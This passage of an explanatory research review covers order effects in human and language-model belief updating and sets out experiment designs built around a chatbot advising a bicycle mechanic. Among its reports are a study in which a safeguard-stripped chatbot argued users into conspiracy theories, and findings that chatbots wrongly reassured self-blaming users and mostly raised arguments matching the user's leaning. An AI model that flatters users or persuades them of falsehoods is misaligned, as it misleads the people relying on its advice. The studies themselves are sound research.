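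The closest true test of order effects with an AI system is older and involved no conversation. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals, each with a label that supposedly came from an image classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some people saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Everyone rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five photographs. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had studied entomology for at least a year, and the rest knew little about it.

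Order made no significant difference to the novices' trust, which stayed high throughout, probably because they couldn't spot the mistakes. Experts who first saw the correct labels started with high trust and lost it as the mistakes appeared. Those who first saw the wrong labels started with low trust, which recovered only a little. One of them noticed that the system had improved but wrote that its earlier mistakes were "too scandalous".

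Nourani and colleagues emphasise that the experts' average trust over the eight ratings was much higher when the correct labels came first. This comparison shows less than it seems to, because even someone who kept a perfect tally of the system's accuracy would produce a large difference. When people gave their ratings, the system's accuracy so far averaged about 80% if the correct labels came first and 17% in the other order, although it finished at 47.5% in both.

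The accuracy estimates people gave at the end are a fairer test, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 labels. Order also affected the experts' estimates, which were higher among those who had seen the correct labels first. This primacy effect agrees with the belief-adjustment model, which predicts a pull towards primacy in a series as long as 40 items. However, order had no significant effect on responses to a longer trust questionnaire, also given at the end, though the result was close to significant.

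Later work adds some support for the idea that a bad start matters. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had 234 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI system. Some of them first practised on eight examples that showed where the system was right and where it was wrong. The examples ran from good advice to bad, from bad to good, or in random order. The researchers hoped the practice would teach people when to trust the advice, but it made them rely on it less. The researchers suggest that seeing the system's weaknesses early may be why.

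People's impression of an AI system can also carry over from one task to the next. Biswas and colleagues had people work with the same simulated AI on grammar, travel plans and questions about images. Its accuracy differed between tasks, so how well it did on one was a poor guide to how well it would do on the next. Still, each extra 10 points in people's rating of its accuracy at the end of one task went with 3 to 4 extra points at the start of the next. Some of this may come from people who trust AI in general and rate everything highly. But if much of it is carry-over, a chatbot that has just corrected the mechanic's grammar well could get some undeserved credit when it starts to discuss her van.

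These three studies measured trust in the system, not belief in its answers. A change in trust can look like a contrast effect, so a researcher who moves a caution to the start of a chat should ask participants about both.

### Corrections after a false claim

Some experiments contain an argument followed by its opposite. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, average belief started at about 55 out of 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it.

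People who had heard the case for the theory then had a second conversation, in which they learned that the chatbot had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted one by one. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In a second study, with the standard version of GPT-4o, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, to about 3 points below the start. One participant, who suspected that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, went from 49 to 99 and then down to 10.

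This looks like a strong recency effect, and the contrast rule can explain some of it. In the first study, arguing against a theory removed about 22% of people's belief in it. Removing the same share from the higher level that belief had reached before the correction would lower it by about 15 points instead of 12. That leaves about 4 of the 19 points unexplained. Unlike an ordinary counterargument, a correction also reveals that the source of the earlier claims was lying. People who learn this have good reason to discard whatever belief those claims had added, and perhaps to become more suspicious of the theory as well.

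Costello and colleagues can't say how much of the result came from order, because the correction always came second. The belief-adjustment model predicts what would happen in the reverse order. Suppose that, whether it comes first or second, the case against the theory removes about 22% of a person's existing belief and the case for it removes about 30% of their remaining doubt. People who hear the case for the theory first would then end at about 53 or 54, and people who hear it last would end at about 60. The difference of nearly 7 points is slightly smaller than most of the recency effects in studies of jurors, physicians and students.

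To test this, the researchers would have to give the argument for the conspiracy theory last, then correct it after the final rating so that no participant left misled. They would also need to remove the announcement that the first chatbot had lied, since it makes sense only after the lie. It would also be worth adding a delay before measuring belief. Costello and colleagues measured it right after the correction, and Miller and Campbell's experiment with the damages suit suggests that the side people heard first can regain some influence after a week.

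## Do language models answer differently when evidence is reordered?

If a chatbot's conclusions depend on the order of earlier turns, reordering those turns will also change its next reply, so the user will receive different content as well as a different order.

This could change the user's belief more than the order itself does. In the earlier calculation with the belief-adjustment model, the bicycle mechanic ended at 77% after five extensions, each of which removed a fifth of her remaining doubt, and at 72% if a caution came first. That calculation assumed that the chatbot would be just as encouraging after the caution. If an early caution instead makes its later replies slightly weaker, so that each removes only 15% of her remaining doubt, she ends at 62%. The caution then lowers her belief by 15 points, 10 of them through its effect on the chatbot.

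### Moving one result through a list

The simplest test is to give a model the same evidence in several orders and compare its answers. Igoe, Grand and colleagues did this in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (October 2026), using problems built from published biology. Each problem states a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug makes a certain gene more active in one line of cancer cells, and lists the results of related experiments. The model then gives the probability that another experiment, whose result it hasn't seen, supports the hypothesis.

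For the order test, the researchers put one strongly supportive result in position 1, 4, 7 or 10 among nine neutral ones, which stayed in the same order. They used 256 problems in each of three fields, and compared the model's odds when the supportive result came first with its average over the three later positions. They measured the difference in decibans, a logarithmic unit in which adding 10 multiplies the odds by ten. The last column below converts the averages into percentages for a model that would otherwise answer 50%.

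| Model | Reasons before answering | Advantage of first position (decibans) | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier version | No | +1.01 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3 | No | +0.69 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 | Yes | +0.20 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0 | No | +0.18 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Yes | −0.03 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | −0.27 | 48.4% |
| Ibis0 | Yes | −0.27 | 48.4% |

The researchers made the Ibis0 family of models by training Qwen3, an open model, on problems of this kind. Four of the seven models showed primacy, two showed a slight advantage for later positions, and the figure for GPT-5.6-sol was indistinguishable from zero.

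If the reader revises an opinion after each result, the belief-adjustment model doesn't predict primacy here. In evaluation mode, the position of the one supportive result shouldn't matter. In estimation mode, the neutral results after it would weaken its effect, which produces recency. Primacy would require something else, such as less weight on later items.

Switching on reasoning, so that the model writes out its thinking before it answers, reduced the advantage of the first position by about half a deciban in both Qwen3 and Ibis0. This removed most of the primacy in Qwen3, but in Ibis0 it turned a small advantage for the first position into a slightly larger one for the later positions. Reasoning therefore seems to shift influence towards later evidence rather than make a model indifferent to order.

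The version of Ibis0 that writes a probability without reasoning also shows why an experimenter should test the middle positions. The supportive result had about as much influence in last place as in first, so comparing only those two positions would have shown almost no order effect.

The models' accuracy did not predict how sensitive they were to order. The classifier version of Ibis0, which outputs a number directly instead of writing it as text, made the most accurate forecasts of any model and also had the largest primacy effect.

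None of this tests the contrast rule, which requires conflicting evidence. Igoe and colleagues paired a supportive result with an equally strong opposing one and presented the pair in both orders. But they were studying how models combine conflicting evidence, so they averaged the two orders, which cancels out any advantage of coming last.

### How often the answer changes

An average can hide a lot of order sensitivity, because increases on some problems may cancel out decreases on others. *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, an audit by Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (June 2026), avoids this by counting answer changes in either direction. They asked 18 models, all able to process images as well as text, each question in six orders, and counted a question as a flip if the six answers were not all the same.

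| What the researchers reordered | Average flip rate, 18 models | Gemini Pro 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed text and images | 50% | 25% |
| Passages of evidence | 41% | 13% |
| Multiple-choice options | 36% | 11% |
| Ranked documents | 26% | 8% |
| Sets of images | 24% | 10% |

More capable models generally changed their answers less often when evidence was reordered. Gemini Pro 3.1 was the most stable, changing its answers about 13% of the time on average across the five kinds of reordering. The least stable, a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged 62%.

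These rates overstate the effect of order, because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. On a set of medical questions, Gemini Pro's answers varied in 20% of cases when the researchers reordered the evidence, and in 11% when they repeated the same order six times. Order may therefore account for only about half of the flips on those questions. The researchers ran this comparison at the audit's own settings only on the two Gemini models. They also tested open models, but with more randomness in word choice than in the main audit, so it isn't clear how much of the 41% average comes from order.

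Extra reasoning helped in this audit too, but only on hard questions. When the researchers raised the limit on Gemini Pro's reasoning from about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to 24,000, its flip rate on the medical questions fell from 41% to 28%. On an easier test, the rate stayed at around 11%.

A user can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to spot an unstable answer. In another test, seven models received medical evidence in three instalments and rated their confidence after each. Their answers flipped 9 to 62 percentage points more often than their final confidence implied. If a chatbot tells the mechanic it is 90% sure her van will make money, it could still have answered differently had the same points come up in another order.

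The results closest to an ordinary chat are the ones that Paruchuri and colleagues trust least. They also reordered the turns of dialogues, but moved these results to an appendix because they had scored them in several incompatible ways:

- On a benchmark called MultiChallenge, accuracy was only 0.7% even in the original order. A model that is almost always wrong can switch from one wrong answer to another, so its flip rate means little.
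- On artificial dialogues made from question-answering datasets, the two Gemini models changed their exact answers in 8.5% to 18.5% of cases. They were right 69% to 95% of the time, so these are the most interpretable of the dialogue results.
- On samples from MultiChallenge and another dialogue benchmark, language models acting as judges decided whether the meaning of the answers had changed. They found changes in 50% to 85% of cases, but two of the judges agreed with each other only modestly.

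With a range from 8.5% to 85%, we can hardly estimate how often reordering a real chat would change the model's answer. The model may also be right to change its answer in some cases, since shuffling a dialogue can make a turn refer to something nobody has said yet.

### Bayesian on average

Some researchers see order sensitivity as evidence that language models don't reason in a Bayesian way. Chlon and colleagues accept that a model's answer for any one order of the evidence will usually differ from the Bayesian answer, but they argue that the average of its answers over many orders can still be close.

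Their argument uses a common way of scoring predictions, in which the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Call the extra penalty, compared with a Bayesian's, the excess loss. Then:

average excess loss of single orders = excess loss of the averaged prediction + J

J is never negative, and it is zero only if every order gives the same prediction. So a model's averaged prediction is always at least as good as its typical prediction from one order.

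Suppose the Bayesian answer is 70%, and a model answers 60% in one order and 80% in the other, so only the average of its answers is correct. With logarithms to base 2, the excess losses are 0.031 and 0.041 bits, so J is 0.036 bits. This is a tiny penalty for answers that differ by 20 percentage points. A model can therefore be very nearly Bayesian by this measure even when its answers would lead the mechanic to different decisions.

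Averaging a model's predictions over several orders, the obvious remedy for order effects, barely improved them in one test. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,200 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by eight worked examples. They shuffled the examples 16 ways and averaged the resulting probabilities. Accuracy went from 69.9% to 70.1%, a difference well within chance, and the loss fell by about 0.003 bits. The averaged prediction was wrong on 359 questions. On 319 of these, the model had been wrong in every order, so no method of combining those orders could have produced the right answer.

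Averaging helped more when the researchers shuffled passages of evidence for factual questions. The gain was about 0.15 bits per token for the same Qwen model, but only 0.014 for Llama 3.1 8B. Benefits were also modest in the June audit, where a majority vote over three orders raised average accuracy from 62.9% to 64.8%, and a vote over six raised it to only 64.0%.

Averaging over different orders is harder to apply to a chat, because the order of some turns carries information that averaging would discard. There is also no obvious way to average six different paragraphs of business advice, as there is with probabilities. Averaging makes more sense when a chatbot must use a list of documents to give a number or choose between a few options.

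### Training that may remove the effect

Another option is to train a model to reach the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. It has to work out how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

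The researchers compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B, an open model, that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on the task. One had learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian, and the other from the flights that users preferred. In the final round, the first version agreed with the Bayesian's recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%. Shuffling the first four rounds did not significantly change either figure. The researchers also estimated the models' beliefs about the user from their internal activity, and order made no difference to these estimates.

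It is less clear that the training caused this. The original model performed close to chance, or one in three, and a model that is mostly guessing has little accuracy to lose when the order changes. Accuracy can also stay at 84% while individual recommendations change, if about as many become right as become wrong. A count of flips, like the one in the June audit, would show whether individual recommendations changed.

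Training on correct answers doesn't always have the same result. The classifier version of Ibis0 was also trained this way, but its primacy effect was larger than that of the Qwen3 model it came from.

### Evidence that arrives one piece at a time

In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) asked models to predict the rest of an unknown curve from a few of its points. They added points one at a time and measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to the numbers it wrote.

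Each new point rules out some possible curves, so confidence would ideally rise steadily. Instead, the language models' confidence fell at first and then recovered. It fell earlier if the most informative points came first, and later if they came last. This difference in timing might be harmless, since even a perfect reasoner's beliefs along the way depend on the order of the evidence. However, the language models could also end in different states depending on the order, whereas a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves, always ended in the same state when the researchers gave it the same points.

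The models recovered least from a misleading point that came late, when few supporting points were left to correct it. This resembles the card-guessing experiment, in which one more supporting card removed most of the effect of a conflicting one. The models in this study answered without reasoning, the condition in which Igoe and colleagues found the most primacy.

In *BayesBench*, a set of tests that measures a model's beliefs during a conversation, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) asked a multiple-choice question after each turn and recorded the probability that the model gave to each option. They repeated every question with the options rotated through all the positions, so that a preference for option A, for example, would cancel out.

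The tests used seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Both families, released in 2024, are much weaker than the leading chatbots of late 2026, so the effects may be larger or smaller in those chatbots.

In the first task, models received 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted the next flip after each one. Small models often gave probabilities too close to 50%, and larger ones often gave probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. The researchers also compared giving the flips one per turn with putting all the flips so far into a single prompt. The format visibly changed small models' predictions, even though the flips and their order were the same. The difference shrank as models got larger.

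In the second task, models saw 50 film ratings by a new user, identified which of four types of user this was, and predicted the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type but no better at using it to predict the rating. Answers were scored from 0, a perfect match with the Bayesian answer, to 100, no overlap. For the user's type, the largest Llama model scored 45 and the smallest 61. For the predicted rating, the largest scored 53 and the smallest 28. Some distance from the Bayesian answer was inevitable because the Bayesian calculation had more detailed information about each type, but a model can apparently be better at identifying a user's type and still give a worse prediction.

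### When the model takes part in the conversation

The third task is more like the mechanic's chat. Samanta and colleagues took 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They split each story into segments and delivered them in two ways. In passive delivery, the model received the segments one at a time, with only neutral acknowledgements between them. In active delivery, a simulated user told the model the same story over several messages, and the model replied as an adviser.

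Active conversation made models less likely to blame the user. This bias was greatest early on, when most of the facts were background. The larger models corrected much of it as more damaging facts emerged, but smaller ones tended to keep it. By the end, active conversation had increased the models' errors when the user was in the wrong and reduced them when the user wasn't. These changes mostly cancelled out, so a researcher who looked only at overall accuracy could easily have missed the bias. Overall accuracy fell noticeably only for the Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

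The simulated users told their stories in a neutral, self-blaming or defensive way. The style had no clear effect on the models' final verdicts, but it did affect their replies. When users blamed themselves, models wrongly reassured them in 6% to 20% of turns, compared with at most 5% for the other styles. When users were defensive, models sympathised more with them than with the other person. So a chatbot could give the mechanic quite different advice without changing its estimate of her chances.

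A fourth task, on medical symptoms, suggests that active conversation does more than bias models in the user's favour. Even when simulated patients described their symptoms accurately, active conversation lowered the final probability that five of the seven models gave to the correct level of urgency by 5 to 17 percentage points. The two largest models showed no clear change.

These comparisons don't identify the cause, because active delivery changes several things at once. The simulated user rewords the story, the model has someone to advise, and the model's own replies become part of the text it processes next. The last change could be especially important, because Mehta and colleagues estimated that in the logs of users who reported psychological harm, the chatbot's earlier messages were the largest influence on its later ones. An experimenter could test this by keeping the simulated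 user's messages and replacing the model's replies with neutral ones.

The experiment also kept every story in its original order. When the user was in the wrong, most of the evidence for this came late. So we don't know whether the pro-user bias would have developed if the most damaging facts had come first.

### How far long contexts move a model

Some changes in a model's position appear only over long conversations or large amounts of text. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question before and after having them debate, read about or research the subject. They also gave models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position, to compare what the models stated with what they did.

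After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 changed its stated answer 54.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 24.9%. Reading had smaller effects. After reading long texts by political writers, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political issues, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% when it searched for material itself.

The debate figures probably overstate how easily models change their answers in general. The researchers chose subjects on which models from different companies tend to disagree, including requests that one model would accept and another refuse. Models may hold unusually weak positions on these subjects.

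When one model tried to persuade another over two to ten rounds, stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off, but the models' choices of tools kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A chatbot might therefore seem to have settled on a view while its actions keep changing, which matters more as people let chatbots act for them.

The way the researchers measured stated beliefs may explain part of this plateau. Once a yes-or-no answer has switched, a further argument in the same direction can't switch it again. Some kinds of drift also didn't level off. When models read conservative texts, they generally changed more answers as the reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while with progressive texts most of the changes came early.

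The researchers changed how much the models read or discussed, but did not put the same material in a different order, so these results are not evidence of primacy. An early jump in a person's ratings isn't evidence of primacy either, for the same reason.

### Why "primacy" can mean different things

People who judge conflicting evidence step by step usually show recency, often of 8 to 10 percentage points. In October's biology test, the models that answered without reasoning showed primacy of 1 to 6 points. The tasks may explain some or all of this difference, since the people weighed conflicting items while the models saw one informative item among neutral ones.

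People and language models also seem to misjudge the strength of evidence differently. People often revise their beliefs too little, while every model in the biology test revised too much on average. Qwen3 without reasoning made revisions about eight times as large as the outcomes justified.

Even if people and models showed equally strong primacy, the causes might differ. A person's attention may wander, or a first impression may change how they interpret what follows. A model doesn't get tired, and its input still contains the first turn word for word when it writes its hundredth reply. A week's delay changed which side of a damages suit influenced people more, but a model given the same transcript a week later has the same input.

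One source of order effects in language models, the signal that marks each token's position, has no obvious human counterpart. When Chlon and colleagues reset this signal at the start of each example in a list, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions varied only about a twentieth as much between orders as before. The same change made predictions much worse in another task, where the model needed to be sensitive to order because the first example carried special meaning.

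The researchers also trained small networks from scratch. The networks' predictions changed with the order of the input when they had any of four common kinds of position signal, but not when they had none. This is partly by design, because the researchers chose a type of network that can't detect order without a position signal. Most chatbots can, because they process text from left to right, so later turns can't affect how they process an early one.

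Order effects in people and models could still share a cause. Paruchuri and colleagues suggest that training data may contain too many fixed conventions, such as search results that list the best match first. A model could learn from these that early items matter more, much as listeners learn to expect a speaker's arguments in a certain order. If so, a warning that the order is arbitrary should weaken the effect.

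Igou and Bless found no reliable order effect in people after discrediting the expectation behind it. Paruchuri and colleagues tried something similar with five models, adding a short disclaimer about order to the prompt. The models' flip rates rose by 2 percentage points on average. This is only weak evidence against a shared cause in people and models, because a model may fail to apply an instruction even when a learned expectation makes it sensitive to order.

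## How can turns be reordered when each one answers the last?

Suppose a researcher shuffles the bicycle mechanic's chat about her repair van. Her remark that the winter problem is "easy to fix" may come before anyone has mentioned winter. People who read this version might judge the business differently, but the researcher couldn't tell whether the order of the evidence or the confusing text caused the difference.

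### What a shuffle breaks

Li, Zhang and Ye (2026) measured some of this damage in *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*. They had picked 10,000 dialogues for training language models. To test how much these depended on the order of their turns, they swapped neighbouring question-and-answer pairs and reordered the turns in blocks of two or four. In a harsher test, they separated the questions from their answers.

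For each answer, they compared the things it named with the things named in earlier turns:

anchoring = 2 × shared names / (names in the answer + names in earlier turns)

If a reply names the van, the offices and helmets, and earlier turns named the van, the offices, the shop and the queue, anchoring is 2 × 2 / (3 + 4), or 0.57. A second measure, novelty, is the share of an answer's names that are new, here one third. The table shows the averages for the 20% of dialogues that relied most on earlier turns.

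| Version | Anchoring | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.514 | 0.714 |
| Neighbouring pairs swapped | 0.497 | 0.707 |
| Blocks of two | 0.504 | 0.708 |
| Blocks of four | 0.498 | 0.707 |
| Questions separated from answers | 0.407 | 0.713 |

Anchoring fell by only 2% to 3% when each question stayed with its answer, but by 21% when they were separated. So researchers who reorder a chat should keep each message with its reply.

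The small drop doesn't mean that the other shuffled dialogues still made sense. The measure counts shared names, so it would miss a misplaced "easy to fix". The collections that Li and colleagues chose from also averaged only four or five turns per dialogue, so there was little to shuffle. And they analysed the text without asking anyone to read it, so the result doesn't show how shuffling affects readers' beliefs.

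In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on tasks by cutting the instructions into pieces and revealing at most one per turn. Their rules required pieces that don't refer to each other in a way that implies an order. In one arithmetic problem, the first piece asks how long it will be before a boy called Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and the other four give details such as how fast he makes snowballs and how fast they melt. The question always comes first, so the other four pieces can come in 24 orders.

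Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, objected that a random order can be incoherent, for example if a request to change a variable comes before the variable's definition. They instead put the pieces into one natural sequence, which avoids the incoherence but leaves no other order to compare it with, so an order effect can't be measured. Laban and colleagues describe a simulated user that picked whichever piece fitted the conversation best, not the random shuffling that Liu and colleagues criticise. Their procedure wouldn't suit an order experiment either, because the chatbot's replies would help to determine the order.

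### Permissible orders

A better solution is to allow every order that makes sense. The researcher lists the turns and draws an arrow from each turn to any turn that depends on it. An order is allowed if every arrow points forwards, so that no turn refers to something not yet said.

In the mechanic example, the three extensions are that offices might pay her to service bicycles, that they could sign yearly contracts, and that the contracts could pay for a second van. The three cautions are that winter is quiet, that the loan is still due then, and that she might have to borrow more to reach spring. Within each set, each point builds on the one before it, but neither set depends on the other.

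| Links between six turns | Permissible orders |
|---|---|
| None | 720 |
| Two chains of three | 20 |
| One chain of six | 1 |

Six independent turns can be arranged in 6! = 720 orders. If they form two chains of three, in which each turn answers the last, only 720 / (6 × 6) = 20 orders keep both chains in sequence, because each chain allows just one of the six arrangements of its own turns. If all six turns form a single chain, only the original order works. A researcher therefore can't run an order experiment by shuffling most real chats, and has to write material with fewer links between turns.

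To check for missing arrows, the researcher can show each turn to people who have read only the opening message and the turns it supposedly depends on. If they can't follow it, an arrow is missing.

A program can give every order the same chance by listing all 20 and drawing one at random. If it instead tosses a coin between the two chains at each step, it will produce three extensions followed by three cautions one time in eight, but a strict alternation that starts with an extension only one time in 32.

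A permissible order can still change what a turn means. Yearly contracts would bring in money during the winter, so they sound like a solution when suggested after the warning about winter, but like just another way to sell repairs when suggested before it. Responding differently to the two orders is therefore reasonable, and a researcher testing for bias should replace the contracts with something unrelated to winter.

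### Scripts and blocks

The easiest way to get many permissible orders is to write turns that don't depend on each other. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) used suitable material. 391 people read packages of three messages from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinion, and rated their opinion of the topic after each package. The researchers chose messages that made sense on their own and varied in stance. Three such messages have six permissible orders, so an order experiment could show every package in all six.

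With a script like this, everyone reads the same words, so a reliable difference between the groups' final ratings must come from the order. But people who read three unconnected messages are barely having a conversation. The script also can test only the order of separate arguments, not of incremental extensions, because an extension builds on the user's last message and so can't be fully self-contained.

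The researcher can keep those links by moving whole blocks and leaving the order within each block unchanged. One group sees the three extensions and then the three cautions, and the other sees the cautions first. Only the first message in each block needs special care, because it has to make sense both straight after the opening and after the other block.

Swapping blocks doesn't show which turn within a block matters, or what effect a caution has in the middle of the encouragement. People may also treat a block as a single large item, and the mock jurors who judged each side's evidence as a whole showed no reliable order effect.

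With four blocks there are 24 orders, which is more groups than most experiments can fill. Researchers often use a balanced square instead, in which each row is the order for one group:

| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each block appears once in each position and comes immediately before each of the others exactly once. For example, A comes just before B in group 1, D in group 2 and C in group 4. For any two blocks, each comes earlier than the other in two of the four groups. Arranging orders this way is called counterbalancing, and it prevents any block from having an advantage, on average, because of its position or the blocks next to it.

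Researchers usually counterbalance to cancel out order effects, but here the aim is to measure them. If C is the block of cautions, the square puts it in all four positions, but the other blocks move too. A difference between groups 1 and 3 could come from the cautions' position or from the new order of A, B and D. The researcher needs more of the 24 possible orders to separate these two effects.

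The square also requires blocks that make sense in any order. If D is about a second van and makes sense only after B, which introduces the office work, the orders for groups 3 and 4 won't work because they put D before B. With three blocks, achieving the same balance requires all six possible orders.

### A live chatbot with a schedule

Scripts leave out users' unexpected replies. To keep them, the researcher can give a live chatbot a list of points in a random order and instruct it to answer whatever the user writes before raising the next point. The user has a real conversation, but the wording differs for every user.

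The chatbot may not keep to the schedule. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, even the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. If the mechanic is very enthusiastic, a chatbot might soften the caution or leave it out. It might also mention winter three turns early because she asked about it.

One way to check is to adapt a method from the same experiment. The researchers listed 201 considerations across 30 decisions, and a language model marked which ones the chatbot had raised in each of about 10,000 conversations. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of human assistants. For an order experiment, the model would also have to record the turn in which each consideration came up. The list should be short because people and the chatbot exchanged only about nine messages in three minutes, which would leave room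 for four or five considerations.

If the chatbot misses its schedule in some conversations, it is safer to keep everyone in the group they were assigned to and report how often this happened. Dropping those conversations could bias the comparison, because the chatbot may have missed its schedule most often with the keenest users.

Even when the schedule works, an early point can change how the chatbot presents a later one. For example, *Ask WhAI* (2025) had language models play a paediatrician and several specialists in a 16-encounter diagnosis. It ran the diagnosis six times, varying the order in which a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist appeared. Both the paediatrician's and the rheumatologist's belief scores differed with the order, so the paediatrician may have received different evidence in each version.

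### Reading a chat and living through it

Results from scripts might not apply to live chats, because people may respond differently to a conversation they take part in than to one they only read. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared people who read paragraphs their partner had written beforehand with people who discussed the topics live on Telegram. In both groups, the partner was either a person or a chatbot. The paragraphs weren't transcripts of the live discussions, though, so the groups differed in what they read as well as in whether they took part. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, also compares a live dialogue with a single tailored message.

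A paired design can test whether taking part in a chat changes people's minds more than reading it does. One person chats live with the model, and a second reads the transcript at the same pace and gives ratings at the same points. If the people who chatted change their minds more than their readers do, taking part probably made a difference. A third person could read the same transcript in another permissible order, if it has one.

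The reader's situation still differs from the mechanic's. The chatbot answered the mechanic's worries, which the reader may not share, and the reader's job isn't at stake. Choosing readers whose starting belief is similar to the mechanic's helps, but they are still judging someone else's plan.

### Saving a conversation and continuing it twice

A researcher can also save a conversation partway through and continue copies of it in different ways. For example, after the third reply, one copy gets a caution and then an extension, and the other gets the extension first. Everything before that point is identical, including anything the user wrote in their own words.

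Continuing from a saved conversation works especially well for testing a chatbot, because the researcher can do it a hundred times and see how much the replies vary by chance alone. A person can't go back to the saved point, so each participant gets one continuation, chosen at random, and the researcher compares group averages. The method measures only the effect of order after the saved point, so it can't show the effect of a caution given at the start of the conversation.

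The reverse arrangement, with different histories and the same next message, shows whether the order of earlier points changes the chatbot's later behaviour. The mechanic could ask "Should I hand in my notice?" at the end of two chats with the same points in different orders. If the answers from the two chats differ more than answers from repeated runs of the same chat, the order has affected the chatbot.

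### Reordering personal disclosures

In *Beyond Small Talk*, published in October 2026, Kwok, Ning and colleagues used this arrangement to study how chatbots respond as people open up. Their study is the closest model so far for an experiment on the order of turns. They graded what a user reveals from depth 1, public facts (such as a work project), to depth 4, emotional vulnerability (such as feeling like a fraud).

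A language model played 42 invented users, whose conversations with four chatbots followed set sequences of depths. The researchers then added the same test message to the end of different conversations. Three of the four chatbots also served as judges, rating the replies for 26 behaviours, such as empathy or accepting the user's framing. Each experiment usually gave 416 comparisons (4 chatbots × 4 depths of test message × 26 behaviours).

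Users' earlier messages did affect the replies. When two conversations reached the same depth by different routes, 119 of 832 comparisons showed a significant difference. In one case, a user described focusing on work and climbing. A chatbot called this "a really smart and protective way to manage your energy" after a conversation that had opened up gradually, but called the same explanation a "shield" after one that had been emotional throughout.

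To test whether order was responsible, Kwok and colleagues rearranged the sequences but kept the average depth, the deepest level, and the position of the deepest turn the same.

| Original sequence | Reordered versions | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 | 1 2 2 1 3 3 4; 2 2 1 1 3 3 4; 3 1 2 1 2 3 4; 2 2 3 1 1 3 4; 3 2 2 1 1 3 4 | 5 of 416 |
| 4 3 3 2 2 1 1 | 4 3 2 2 3 1 1; 4 2 2 3 3 1 1 | 1 of 416 |

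These numbers are tiny, even though the tests could detect some differences. Comparing the longest exposure to depth 4 with a conversation that stayed at depth 1 gave 85 significant differences out of 416. When the researchers excluded conversations with turns that had missed their intended depth, the six order differences fell to one.

In another experiment, they moved a single depth-4 disclosure through six positions among depth-1 turns, and only 8 of 376 comparisons showed a difference. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to move a caution in a live chat, because it suggests that the chatbot's later replies may not change much. It also shows why both versions must contain the same amount of each kind of material, since differences in amount could easily outweigh the effect of order.

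All the versions in the table's first row end with 3 4, and all those in the second row end with 1 1. A chatbot influenced only by the last two disclosures would therefore have shown no order effect, even though that would be an extreme case of recency. With the deepest turn held in place, each row has 90 possible orders, and the researchers tried six of one and three of the other. They also combined the reordered versions in each row before comparing them with the original, so opposite effects could have cancelled out.

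The researchers also didn't reorder the same turns. The language model wrote new text for every sequence, so random differences in wording could have hidden a small effect of order. The result doesn't test the belief-adjustment model either, because the researchers measured how chatbots behaved rather than what people believed. The model's contrast rule also doesn't apply, since a sad disclosure isn't evidence against a cheerful one.

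### A complete design for the repair van

In an experiment to test the model's predictions about the mechanic's business, participants would take the mechanic's part in a scripted chat. The design crosses order (extensions first or cautions first) with response mode (step-by-step or end-of-sequence judgement).

Everyone rates the same claim, that the van will make a profit in its first year. The claim shouldn't include reasons. *Just the Facts* points out that in research on conspiracy beliefs, the statement people rate often contains the evidence they gave for it. A lower rating may then mean only that they no longer accept that evidence, even though they still believe in the conspiracy.

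The chat has two blocks of three replies:

| Place in block | Extensions | Cautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offices might pay her to service staff bicycles in their car parks | Few people have bicycles repaired in winter |
| 2 | Staff could buy locks and helmets from the van while they wait | The loan on the van is due in those quiet months too |
| 3 | With that stock on board, she could also supply local cycling clubs | She might have to borrow more to get through to spring |

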